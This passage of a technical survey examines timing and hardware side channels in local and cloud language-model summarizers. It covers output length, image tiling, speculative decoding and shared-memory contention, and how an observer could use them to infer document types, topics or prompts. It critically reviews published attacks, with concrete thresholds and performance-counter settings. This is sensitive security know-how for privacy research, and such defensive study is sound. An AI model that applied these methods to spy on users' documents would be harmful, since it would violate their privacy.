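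Genre seems to have some effect of its own. Science fiction stories and government reports had almost the same average length, but the reports produced summaries that were 46 words longer, which would add about 5.6 seconds on the Pixel. A threshold corrected for input length could exploit this kind of difference, and it could help most when truncation makes two long documents look identical. No one appears to have tested how often it would classify a single document correctly.

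Newer models show a broadly similar pattern. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, among others. English summaries averaged 86 words for news and 127 for government reports. In Chinese, the averages were 147 for news, 222 for medical papers and 262 for reports. The table also gives English averages of 60 words for summaries of long medical papers and 108 for summaries of short booking dialogues. These two figures appear to be swapped, so they are poor evidence for or against the pattern.

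The lengths of summaries written by people differ much more by genre. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) used collections in which human-written summaries averaged 52 words for news, 202 for medical papers and 841 for Indian Supreme Court cases. If the lengths of the news and medical summaries followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a cutoff at 84 words would separate them correctly about 93% of the time. The court summaries varied so widely in length that their standard deviation was larger than their average.

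A summarizer that copied these conventions would reveal a good deal about a document's type through the length of its output. But the conventions come from separate collections with different purposes, and a general-purpose summarizer usually follows one instruction for every document. Bhatnagar and colleagues set a word limit in the prompt when they generated their own summaries with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

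The choice of model can affect summary length as much as the genre does. In *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025), six models summarized the same 33 news articles, and their average lengths ranged from 91 to 182 tokens. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that the better small models produced summaries of about 50 to 70 words, while those from weak models were typically over 100 words. An observer who assumed the wrong model could easily mistake a long news summary for a summary of a medical paper.

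### What timings of local summarizers suggest

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) reports summary length and running time for locally hosted models, though the models date from 2023 and 2024 and ran on two data-centre graphics cards. The table shows the average words per summary and average seconds per document for two of the six models.

| Source text | Mistral 7B, words | Mistral 7B, seconds | Gemma 7B, words | Gemma 7B, seconds |
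|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat dialogue | 48 | 8.3 | 45 | 10.2 |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 108 | 17.9 | 54 | 21.1 |
| News (Newsroom) | 60 | 20.5 | 28 | 23.8 |
| Research paper | 169 | 52.9 | 143 | 63.4 |

All six models took longer to summarize research papers than news or chats. The papers took 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as the CNN/Daily Mail articles. An observer who knew which model was running might therefore use the total time to make a reasonable guess at whether a document was a chat or a research paper.

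The number of output tokens does not explain all of this difference. Every model wrote shorter summaries for the Newsroom articles than for the CNN/Daily Mail articles, but took longer to produce them. The study attributes most of the variation in running time to input length. Its prompts differed between collections, and its word counts are averages over several prompts, so the counts may not match the timed runs exactly. Even so, this result is a reason not to treat total time as a measure of summary length. Zhang and colleagues could do so because their inputs were short.

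The published times are averages without any measure of spread. Two genres with averages of 18 and 53 seconds would be easy to separate if individual times varied by 5 seconds, and much harder if they varied by 30.

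## Telling document images apart by how long a local model takes

Some documents reach a summarizer as pictures, such as a scanned lease or a photographed test result. A vision-language model can read the picture directly, and its running time may depend on the picture's size and shape. In March 2026, Eyal Hadad and Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University tested this on local models in *Shape and Substance*. The running time let them tell square images from tall ones every time, but not documents from X-rays of the same shape.

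### How a model divides a picture

A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens, and a language model, which reads those tokens together with the user's text. Older models such as LLaVA 1.5 resize every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so every image takes about the same amount of work. A full page of print is hard to read at that size, so many newer models process larger images in more detail. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports that one model scored 65.7 on questions about infographics with a fixed 576 image tokens, and 75.9 with a variable number averaging 1,924.

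LLaVA-NeXT, the main model in Hadad and Guri's experiment, uses tiling. It fits the image to a grid of m × n square tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture, which preserves the overall layout. The number of pieces, called patches, is

patches = (m × n) + 1

A tall image split into a 1 × 2 grid produces three patches, and a square image split into a 2 × 2 grid produces five. Each extra patch adds work for the encoder and input tokens to prefill, so the square image takes longer.

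### The timing experiment

Hadad and Guri assume that the attacker has a program running on the victim's computer under the same user account as the model, without administrator rights. The program can't read the model's memory, but it can measure how busy the processor is and how long the burst of activity lasts. This scenario is slightly odd for a desktop computer, where a program can usually open any of its account's files, possibly including the image itself. The timing would matter more on a phone, where apps can't normally read each other's files, but Hadad and Guri did not test one.

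They generated 250 images per category with scripts and ran the models in llama.cpp on two desktops, one with an Intel Core i7-13700 and one with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. The table compares square images with tall ones that have a 1:2 aspect ratio.

| Model and processor | Tall image | Square image | Square ÷ tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, Intel | 48 s | 110 s | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, AMD | 18 s | 29 s | 1.61 |
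| Qwen2-VL, Intel | not given | not given | about 1.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (fixed size), Intel | not given | not given | close to 1 |

On the Intel machine, the times for the two shapes did not overlap, so a cutoff at 80 seconds classified every image correctly. Clearing the system's caches before each run did not change this. LLaVA 1.5 took almost the same time for every shape, which supports the idea that tiling causes the gap.

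If time were proportional to the number of patches, a square image would take 5/3, or about 1.67, times as long as a tall one. The AMD ratio is close to this, but the Intel ratio is much larger, and the paper does not explain why.

Qwen2-VL probably took longer on the square test images because they contained more pixels. Hadad and Guri attribute the result to the same kind of grid, but Qwen2-VL does not use the (m × n) + 1 formula. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen et al., 2026) explains that the model processes an image at or near its original resolution and produces roughly one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. The token count therefore depends on the image's area. A square image of 672 by 672 pixels gives 576 tokens and a tall one of 476 by 952 gives 578, so the two should take almost equally long.

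### What an outside observer would see

The times in the table come from llama.cpp's log, which records how long the model took to process the image and prompt. An attacker would see only the total time, which also includes writing the answer. Hadad and Guri argue that the difference hardly matters because input processing took more than 95% of the total.

That percentage may not apply to normal use. The experimenters restricted the model to a single processor core, which slows the arithmetic-heavy prefill more than decoding. Also, if 110 seconds was over 95% of the total, everything else took less than 6 seconds, so the model probably wrote very little, and writing a summary would take longer.

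Zhan and colleagues measured both phases on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and similar devices, also using llama.cpp. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe photographs at four sizes:

| Image size, pixels | Prefill | Decode | Decode share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1.6 s | 23.5 s | 94% |
| 448 × 448 | 6.3 s | 16.6 s | 72% |
| 672 × 672 | 15.8 s | 17.7 s | 53% |
| 896 × 896 | 18.7 s | 15.8 s | 46% |

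Prefill time still reveals the image size, but, as with text, an observer who sees only the total time could easily misjudge it. The 672-pixel image took 9.5 seconds longer to process than the 448-pixel one. At about 0.16 seconds per output token, the difference would disappear if the smaller image's description were 58 tokens longer.

Longer answers can also give the observer some information about content. With a different model, InternVL3-1B, Zhan and colleagues found that decoding took 13.4 seconds on average for photographs with three to five objects and 19.3 seconds for those with more than ten. Prefill stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds. Decoding times could differ in the same way between crowded and sparse pages, but the study used photographs of everyday scenes, and a limit on summary length would reduce the effect.

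On a phone with a fast AI processor, the timing gaps may be much smaller than on the Intel desktop. *BlueLM-V-3B* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tiling model that encodes an image of 768 by 1,536 pixels in about 2.1 seconds on a MediaTek chip. The image produces nine patches, which the phone processes in batches of four, four and one. If each batch takes about 0.7 seconds, a five-patch image would take about 0.7 seconds longer to encode than an image with three or four patches, which fit in one batch. Extra patches would still lengthen the language model's prefill by adding tokens.

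### Same shape, different content

In a second test, Hadad and Guri ran LLaVA-NeXT on the Intel machine with four kinds of image, all 672 by 672 pixels. They measured the running time and the number of cache misses. A cache miss occurs when data isn't in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor cores, and the processor has to fetch it from the slower main memory.

| Content | Average time | Cache misses, billions |
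|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 107.4 s | 16.9 |
| Document | 107.6 s | 17.6 |
| Natural scene | 109.0 s | 17.8 |
| X-ray | 110.5 s | 17.9 |

X-rays took 2.7% longer than documents, which the experimenters considered indistinguishable from normal variation. This is expected, because images of the same size produce the same number of patches and the model performs the same operations on each. Timing the input phase therefore reveals an image's dimensions, so it helps identify a document's type only if that type tends to have a particular size or shape.

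The experimenters then combined time and cache misses to distinguish four classes. They trained a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no cutoffs, on 70% of the images and tested it on the other 30%.

| Class | Assigned shape | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Tall | 73% |
| Chest X-ray | Tall | 93% |
| Encrypted data (noise) | Square | 100% |
| Technical schematic | Square | 67% |

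Overall accuracy was 84%. If the classes were equally common, time alone would give about 50%, because it identifies the shape but can't distinguish the two classes that share it. The rest of the accuracy came from cache misses. The high figure for X-rays came with many false alarms. The classifier never confused the two shapes, so it must have labelled the remaining 27% of medical reports as X-rays.

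The cache signal disappeared on the AMD machine, where noise and X-rays both averaged 4.6 billion cache misses. An attacker there could identify only the shape. Hadad and Guri suggest that the AMD processor's larger cache, 64 MB compared with 30 MB on the Intel chip, absorbed the difference. They expect smaller devices to leak more for the same reason. Their explanation is plausible, but comparing two processors that differ in many other ways is not enough to establish it.

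### How solid is the cache signal?

Documents and X-rays differed by 1.7% in cache misses, which is less than the 2.7% difference in time that the experimenters dismissed. A small gap can still be useful if the measurements vary little, but the published averages include no measure of spread.

The proposed cause is also uncertain. Hadad and Guri suggest that the encoder extracts more features from a dense image and so uses more memory. But a standard vision encoder reads the same weights and performs the same multiplications whatever the picture contains. Answer length is another possible cause, if the miss counts covered the whole run. If the model occupies 4 GB and the processor fetches it in 64-byte blocks for each output token, each token could cause up to about 62 million misses. An answer five tokens longer could then explain the gap between documents and X-rays. The paper does not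 give the answer lengths needed to test this explanation.

The experimenters also tested the cache signal while another program kept two more processor cores busy. Average cache misses rose from 16.9 to 17.1 billion for noise and from 17.9 to 18.1 billion for X-rays, which left the gap at 1.0 billion. However, these two classes were already the furthest apart. Documents and X-rays differed by only 0.3 billion, and the load test did not include documents. The experimenters also did not measure running time or classification accuracy under load, so the test provides little evidence of how well the timing attack would work on a busy laptop.

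An ordinary program may not be able to count cache misses. Hadad and Guri removed the restrictions on Linux's performance counters while collecting data, but argue that Ubuntu and Debian give unprivileged programs enough access by default. The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* does describe a setting, level 2, that lets such programs measure individual processes. But Ubuntu also has a stricter level 4, which requires special privileges according to Pellizzer (2025) in *CAP_PERFMON insufficient to get perf data*. Cascardo reported open access as an Ubuntu bug in *perf_event_open is not restricted to admin by default*, and the developers released a fix for the affected version. Debian and Android had already restricted the counters when Cook proposed in *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3* that Ubuntu do the same.

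Unlike the attack on shape, the attack on content needs the counters. It is therefore most realistic on a computer whose owner has loosened these settings, as software developers sometimes do to find out why a program is slow.

### Real scans, photos and screenshots

The four-class result depends heavily on the choice of images. The experimenters made every medical report twice as tall as it was wide and every schematic square, so the classifier could separate these two classes by shape alone. A real A4 page is only 1.41 times as tall as it is wide, and a real schematic can have almost any shape.

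The images also came from scripts, which probably produced less variety than real scanners and cameras would. The test was closed-set, meaning that every image belonged to one of the four classes the classifier had trained on. The classifier would have given a holiday photo one of those same four labels. The paper's limitations section covers power management, the sharing of cores between tasks, memory layout, cache size and extreme memory contention, but it does not mention the assigned shapes or the artificial images.

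LLaVA-NeXT's published tiling rule makes it possible to estimate what would happen with more realistic images. LLaVA (2024), the project's release announcement, lists seven grids: 2 × 2, and single rows or columns of two, three or four tiles. The code in *mm utils* picks the grid that preserves the most image detail, and in a tie the one with the least empty space. For a large upright image, this gives:

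- five patches if the height is less than twice the width
- three patches if it is almost exactly twice the width
- four patches if it is between two and three times the width
- five patches again if it is more than three times the width

The table applies this rule and Qwen2-VL's formula to some invented examples. The token counts ignore any size limit set by the software.

| Image | Size, pixels | LLaVA-NeXT patches | Qwen2-VL tokens |
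|---|---|---|---|
| A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch | 1240 × 1754 | 5 | 2,728 |
| Same page at 300 dots per inch | 2480 × 3508 | 5 | 11,000 |
| Small preview of the page | 330 × 467 | 3 | 176 |
| Square X-ray | 1024 × 1024 | 5 | 1,296 |
| Phone photo | 3024 × 4032 | 5 | 15,552 |
| Laptop screenshot | 1920 × 1080 | 5 | 2,584 |
| Phone screenshot | 1080 × 2400 | 4 | 3,230 |
| Shop receipt | 600 × 2400 | 5 | 1,785 |

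With LLaVA-NeXT, most of these images produce five patches and would take about the same time. Timing would distinguish the phone screenshot and the small preview, but it would not separate the scanned page from the X-ray, the photo or the receipt. Hadad and Guri warn that an attacker could tell when an employee is reviewing legal documents rather than technical ones. But under LLaVA-NeXT's tiling rule, a full-size A4 contract and a square schematic would both produce five patches. llama.cpp has its own version of the tiling code, which may differ in some details.

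With Qwen2-VL, the times would vary more, but much of the variation would come from the scanner or camera. Scanning the same page at 300 dots per inch instead of 150 produces about four times as many tokens, while the 150-dot scan and the laptop screenshot differ by only about 6% in token count. An attacker might learn that an office always scans contracts at one setting and correspondence at another, but would have to observe that office first.

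An attacker would also need to know which model is running, because the same image can produce different token counts in different models. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in the newer Qwen3-VL. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* and found that larger images greatly increased the token count in the Qwen family but changed it little in the InternVL family.

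With some models, processing time probably does not reveal an image's dimensions. Apple (2025) describes an on-device model that compresses each image into a fixed number of tokens. In one training stage, Apple resized every image to 672 by 672 pixels and represented it with 144 tokens. If the model handles users' images in the same way, a receipt and an X-ray would take equally long to process. In a model that splits images into tiles, padding every image to the largest grid would also hide its shape, but it would more than double the processing time for tall images on the Intel machine.

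For multi-page scans, the number of pages would probably reveal more than their shape. If the software passes each page to LLaVA-NeXT as an image, a two-page test result would produce 10 patches and a 20-page lease would produce 100. The lease would take at least ten times as long to process, but a 20-page medical file would take about as long as the lease. If the software first extracts the text and summarizes that, the summarizer's running time depends on the length of the text, as with any other document.

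## When generation speed depends on the text

Plain decoding runs at the same speed whatever the text, but speculative decoding generates predictable text faster than surprising text. Google now uses a form of speculative decoding for notification summaries on Pixel phones.

### Draft, check, accept, correct

Because memory bandwidth limits plain decoding, much of the processor's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this idle capacity to check several guesses at once. Their method pairs the main model with a much cheaper drafter and repeats four steps:

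1. Draft: the drafter writes the next k tokens, one after another.
2. Check: the main model processes all k drafts in a single pass and calculates how likely it would have been to write each one. This takes about as long as writing one token normally.
3. Accept: working from left to right, the software keeps any draft that the main model rates at least as likely as the drafter did. If the main model's probability is lower, the software keeps the draft with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
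4. Correct: at the first rejection, the software discards the remaining drafts and picks a replacement from the main model's adjusted probabilities. If all k drafts survive, the same pass supplies one extra token.

Suppose the drafter gives "tenant" and "lessee" a probability of 50% each, while the main model gives them 80% and 20%. The software always keeps a drafted "tenant". It keeps a drafted "lessee" 40% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "tenant". The output is therefore "tenant" 80% of the time, the same as if the main model had worked alone. Overall, the software keeps 70% of the drafted words.

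Every pass yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first draft passes the check, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If each draft passes with the same probability α, the average is 1 + α + α² + … + α^k, which simplifies to

expected tokens per pass = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens, this gives about 3.36 tokens per pass at α = 0.8 and 2.31 at α = 0.6. The table converts such figures into speeds for a hypothetical device that generates 10 tokens per second without speculation and whose drafter takes 5% as long as the main model to produce a token.

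| Acceptance rate (α) | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second | Time for a 90-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 16 | 5.6 s |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 19 | 4.7 s |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 23 | 3.9 s |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 28 | 3.2 s |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 34 | 2.6 s |

Text with an acceptance rate of 0.8 comes out 46% faster than text with a rate of 0.6. A slower drafter would reduce both speeds by the same factor, so the 46% gap would remain. Rates in this range are realistic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found typical values of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the prompt.

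The formula assumes each draft has the same chance of passing, but real text has easy and hard stretches. For one set of news summaries, Leviathan and colleagues predicted a 2.4-fold speed-up and measured a 3.1-fold one. They attribute such gaps partly to this assumption and partly to differences in how well they had optimized the software.

### Which phones and laptops use it

*Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes Google's version, which had reached Pixel 9 and 10 phones by June 2026. Google attached a small drafting head to the finished Gemini Nano v3 model. The head reuses the main model's internal results, so the phone doesn't need a separate drafter. In features such as AI Notification Summaries and Proofread, the head correctly predicts nearly two extra tokens per pass on average. If it drafts three tokens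 at a time, as in Google's explanation of the method, the acceptance rate is about 0.8.

The announcement does not cover Chrome's desktop Summarizer or other makers' phones. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the Galaxy S26 also has Nano v3, but it may lack the drafting head. The next version, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Google's Gemma 4 models. Google released drafters for Gemma 4 in May, and *Accelerating Gemma 4* (2026) reports that they make generation up to three times as fast, so Nano 4 will probably use speculative decoding too.

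Apple used speculative decoding in the 2025 generation of its systems. *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple's guide for developers who customize the on-device model, describes a "system draft model" for this purpose. In *WWDC25 Machine Learning and AI Frameworks group lab*, an automatic session transcript posted by samhenrigold (2025), an Apple engineer says that an app gets two to three times as many tokens per second when it asks the model to count from one to ten. On hard tasks, the draft model guesses wrong more often and the speed drops.

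The engineer also mentioned two things that make the timing harder for an observer to interpret. When an app requests output in a fixed structure, the software blocks tokens that would break the structure. The drafter is then right more often, so some of the speed comes from the app's chosen format rather than the document. A hot phone, a low battery or many open apps also slow the model down.

It is unclear whether Apple's 2026 systems still use a draft model. Apple did not mention one when it described its new on-device models in June. The developer guide no longer applies to these models, but only because Apple stopped supporting custom adapters, as a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* explains.

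One of the new Apple models could leak information through timing in another way. It keeps most of its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and loads a selection that depends on the prompt. If a document on a new subject needs a different selection, loading those parameters might cause a delay that a second document on the same subject would not. This is conjecture, and Apple has published no timings that would test it.

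On laptops, llama.cpp has long supported draft models, but the user or app normally has to switch them on. The benefit varies. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), which tested speculative decoding on an Apple laptop with 18 GB of memory, warns that the software on that platform can undermine the assumptions the method's speed depends on. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) notes that the published gains for newer drafting methods come mainly from Nvidia server hardware. If checking five tokens takes noticeably longer than generating one, speculation saves less time, and a developer may leave it off.

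On a device without speculative decoding or a similar technique, this source of leakage is absent.

### Inferring a topic from arrival times

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested whether these differences in speed reveal what a conversation is about. They set up a server with open-source models and five techniques that make speed depend on the text, including speculative decoding. The attacker was on the network between the user and the server. The packets were encrypted, so the attacker recorded only when each one arrived.

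Simulated users asked for either medical advice or coding help, and each conversation continued for up to eight more turns. The attacker had trained a classifier on other conversations. After ten messages, the classifier identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the technique, compared with 50% for random guessing. Carlini and Nasr summarize this as precision of over 90%.

A summarizer usually writes one short text per document, which gives the attacker much less timing data than a conversation does. Accuracy in these tests rose considerably as the conversation went on, so an attacker would do worse with a single summary than the ten-message figures suggest. Medical advice and code are also unusually different kinds of text, whereas summaries of a lease and a discharge letter would both be in ordinary prose and so would probably be harder to tell apart.

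Results on commercial services were more mixed, and some of them needed packet sizes as well as times:

| Service | What the attacker had to distinguish | Data used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Two known prompts | Times | 94.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Two known prompts | Times | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Two known prompts | Times and packet sizes | 100% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 | Medical or coding question | Times and packet sizes | 79% |
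| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Medical or coding question | Times and packet sizes | 82% |

One of the two known prompts asked for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers, which is close to the largest possible contrast in predictability. Claude's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so arrival times alone did not show the generation speed. It could be recovered by using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held. The website tests used 40 questions, each asked 20 times, so the classifier may have learned to recognize those particular questions as well as the two topics.

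In the same study, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard prompts at the same speed. The April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones, and the attack worked much better on it. Carlini and Nasr conclude that OpenAI had introduced data-dependent speed-ups between the two versions. They also note that quantization and distillation, two common ways of fitting a model onto a phone, do not cause this leak because they speed up all text equally.

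Within a model family, larger models were easier to attack, which suggests that the small models on phones would be harder to attack. Some of the attacker's timing profiles stopped working as the services changed, and the attack's accuracy on GPT-3.5 fell to that of random guessing after about a month. But a phone's model normally changes only with a software update, so a profile should last longer there.

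### Recognizing one of 50 known prompts

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed signal, the number of tokens that each pass produced. In a sequence such as 1, 4, 1, 1, 3, the larger numbers show where the drafter guessed well. Two runs of the same prompt gave very similar sequences, more similar than those from different prompts.

Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which of 50 medical questions a user had sent to a chatbot. The attacker recorded up to 30 answers to each question in advance and trained a classifier on the patterns. The experiment covered four drafting methods. REST copies drafts from a database of earlier conversations, LADE reuses word sequences collected during generation, BiLD runs a separate small model, and EAGLE adds a small drafting network to the main model. The table shows the classifier's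 accuracy at two temperatures, compared with 2% for random guessing.

| Scheme | What the attacker read | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Token counts or packet sizes | 100% | 99.6% |
| LADE | Token counts or packet sizes | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| BiLD | Token counts or packet sizes | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| EAGLE | Packet sizes | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| EAGLE | Arrival times only | 14.4% | 4.8% |

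At a higher temperature, the model's wording varies from run to run, so the recorded patterns match less well. REST was the exception because its drafts succeeded more often and in more stable patterns, which persisted despite the changes in wording.

The last two rows matter most for a local summarizer, which sends no packets. Both come from a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Timing alone was far less informative than packet sizes, so the headline accuracies are a poor measure of what an observer could infer from timing. When the experimenters simulated heavy traffic on the server, the timing result fell from 14.4% to 6.4%. A local observer would avoid network delays and competing customers, so 14.4% is not an upper limit for a phone.

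Timing alone gave over 90% in Carlini and Nasr's study and 14.4% in this one, where the attacker's task was harder. Carlini and Nasr's attacker chose between two topics after ten messages, while this one had to pick one prompt out of 50 from a single answer.

Matching a known prompt is also easier than classifying a new document. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions after training the classifier, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, they trained it on questions about 50 common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the real one. Accuracy was 23% to 36%, against 6% for guessing, so some information about the subject still leaked.

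The stronger result could still help an employer check for a particular severance agreement, as in the earlier token-count example. The employer would summarize the agreement repeatedly on the same model and compare the patterns. This would require a record of the tokens in each pass, which an ordinary performance log doesn't contain.

### Do contracts draft better than news?

Leviathan and colleagues suggested that a very simple drafter might suit summarization, but didn't test it. The drafter searches the document for the summary's latest words and proposes whatever followed them there. If the summary of a lease repeats a clause word for word, the clause comes out in a burst, while a paraphrase would come out at close to normal speed.

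Summarizers might therefore generate text faster for formulaic documents, such as leases and laboratory reports, because those summaries quote more of the original. No one appears to have tested this by running the same model on contracts, medical reports and news.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, confirmed the mechanism for a different task, code editing, where the output repeats much of the input. Copied drafts gave a greater speed-up as the overlap increased, and above a certain overlap they beat the learned drafters. But a summary keeps only a fraction of its source, and copying was less effective than learned drafting on news summaries, as it was on most of the other tasks they tested.

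Google's drafting head and the draft model that Apple described in 2025 are both learned drafters. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE, which Google names as a starting point for its own design, typically yielded two to four tokens per pass and varied little between requests. The yield from copying varied two to five times as much. Any speed difference between document types is therefore likely to be smaller on Google's and Apple's phones than in software that copies drafts from the input.

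*AdaSPEC* (2025), a study of how to train drafters, reports acceptance rates for several kinds of output. The table gives rates for two pairs of models after three rounds of training.

| Output | Pythia 31M drafting for Pythia 1.4B | CodeGen 350M drafting for Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 74% | 81% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 49% | 60% |
| School mathematics | 63% | 83% |
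| Short Python programs | 48% | 89% |

The acceptance rates for the two news collections differ by more than 20 percentage points. For the second pair of models, the rates are almost the same as in the worked example, so with four drafted tokens one set of news summaries would be generated nearly 50% faster than the other. That difference should be measurable, since *DIVERSED* (2026), which used both collections in its tests, found that higher acceptance reliably shortened total time. The gap probably arises because XSum summaries are single sentences that tend to rephrase the article, while CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay closer to its wording. Because both collections are news, an observer could easily mistake a change in summary style for a change in document type.

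The ranking also depends on the models. Python programs had about the lowest acceptance rate with the first pair and the highest with the second, presumably because CodeGen was trained on a lot of code. Fast generation would therefore be good evidence of code on some devices but not on others.

Intuition about which text is predictable can also be wrong. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, compared code, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended chat across 200 prompts. The type of task predicted acceptance better than a draft's depth in the tree of guesses did, which supports the idea that speed carries information about content. However, chat had a higher acceptance rate than the three more formal tasks, even though the model was least certain of its next word there.

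If two document types had fixed acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.6, one short summary would usually be enough to tell them apart. A 90-token summary would need about 27 passes on average for the first type and 39 for the second, and a cutoff at about 32 passes would classify roughly 97% of summaries correctly. But acceptance varies between summaries of the same type. Liu and colleagues found that it varied within a single answer, between requests and between datasets. If the rates for contracts and news both ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, the cutoff would be useless.

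### Seeing passes instead of tokens

The 97% figure also assumes that the observer knows the summary has 90 tokens, which another app on the phone would not know. If the software always drafts the same number of tokens, each pass takes about equally long whether the main model accepts four drafted tokens or none. An app that could follow the processor's activity might count the passes, but not the tokens each produced. Twenty-seven passes could produce a 90-token summary of predictable text or a 62-token summary of less predictable text.

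Speculative decoding makes output length harder for such an observer to estimate. It would weaken the almost perfect local correlation that Zhang and colleagues measured between time and token count, because time would depend on the summary's predictability as well as its length.

Someone reading a performance log can infer more, because the log gives both the token count and the time. In the invented laptop entry from earlier, the model wrote 212 tokens in 10.6 seconds. With speculative decoding, a second entry showing 212 tokens in 7.3 seconds could mean that the text was more predictable, with an acceptance rate of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

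Faster decoding could also mean that the laptop was cooler or less busy. The prefill time in the log can help check this, because speculation speeds up decoding but not prefill. If the laptop still needed 2.5 milliseconds per input token, a general change in its speed would be a less likely explanation. The check is imperfect because another program can slow one phase more than the other.

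## Measuring another program's generation through shared hardware

A performance log shows token counts and times directly. Another app on the same phone or laptop has neither the log nor the tokens, but it can time its own work. If that work slows down whenever the summarizer runs, the app can estimate how long the summary took from the length of the slowdown.

### How a model and its neighbours slow each other

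The slowdown comes from contention, which occurs when two programs need the same part of a computer at once. Each may have to wait for a processor, cache space or its turn to read from memory. A queue for a shared browser model would have a similar effect on two web pages. Language models cause a lot of contention because they read so much from memory. On the MacBook Pro that *GreenBench* (2026) tested, the main processor, graphics processor and AI processor share one pool of memory, so a program can compete with a model for memory even when the two run on different processors.

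*PhaseGate* (2026) measured the effect on two Macs with M4 chips by running database searches alongside a language model. Four simultaneous searches lengthened the time to first token by 6% to 7% and the time per output token by about 60%, probably because decoding depends more on reading from memory than prefill does.

An observer who uses memory heavily could therefore distort the timing. If a Pixel reacted like these Macs, summarizing the truncated contract in the earlier timing example would take about 21.5 seconds instead of 16, and nearly all of the extra time would be in the decode phase. The pattern of memory use matters as well as the amount. In the same study, scattered reads at 2.4 GB per second slowed decoding about as much as an orderly scan at 51 GB per second.

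Everyday apps have less effect. *EnerInfer* (2026) found that apps such as browsers and note-takers barely changed the speed or power use of an on-device model. *Prima.cpp* (2025) found that video, downloads and office apps increased the time per output token by 5% to 18% on home devices.

These studies measured how much other programs slow the model, but an observer needs to know how much the model slows other programs. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model on a phone's AI processor made the foreground app less responsive even though the model's own speed hardly changed. The effect on an app depends on the software that runs the model. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model alongside a mobile game. The game's frame rate fell to zero when the model used only the graphics processor, but did not change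 when the software divided the work among several processors.

A privacy measure can make prefill easier to detect. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to keep a model in protected memory that the device's main operating system cannot read. A benchmark program running at the same time scored up to 6.7% lower than it did alongside an unprotected model, because the device had to move other programs' data to make room. The device moved this data during prefill but not during decoding, so the slowdown could help an observer time prefill separately. However, the test was a worst case that repeatedly emptied the protected memory and started again.

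### Output length through a server's main memory

The closest experiments that convert such delays into token counts use servers. In November 2026, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* tested an attacker who has one GPU in a server while a language model runs on another.

Each GPU has its own memory, but both also use the server's main memory, where the attacker times its own reads. In the main tests, the model was partly stored in main memory, and its GPU kept writing intermediate results there during generation. These writes slightly slowed the attacker's reads until generation ended, so the length of the slowdown indicated the number of output tokens. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and does not have to query the model or open its files. But the two GPUs must share a memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to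 a section of main memory.

When the experimenters fixed the output lengths in advance, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models. The attacker could therefore rank the outputs by length almost correctly, but the correlation does not measure the error in tokens. When the model could stop by itself, within a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. About two thirds of those outputs reached the limit, as summaries might under a tight length cap, so there was less variation in length to detect.

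These correlations also exclude failed runs. The attacker has to find where each request begins and ends, and did so in only six of nine runs on the three larger models. In some failed runs, the normal read time drifted and hid the start or end of a request. In others, the detector split one generation into several.

The experimenters also tested whether an attacker could sort outputs into short, medium and long. On most models, timing did no better than a coarse measure of how busy the system was, so an observer who can already read a device's overall activity may gain little from the more elaborate timing measurement.

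### Detecting a refusal

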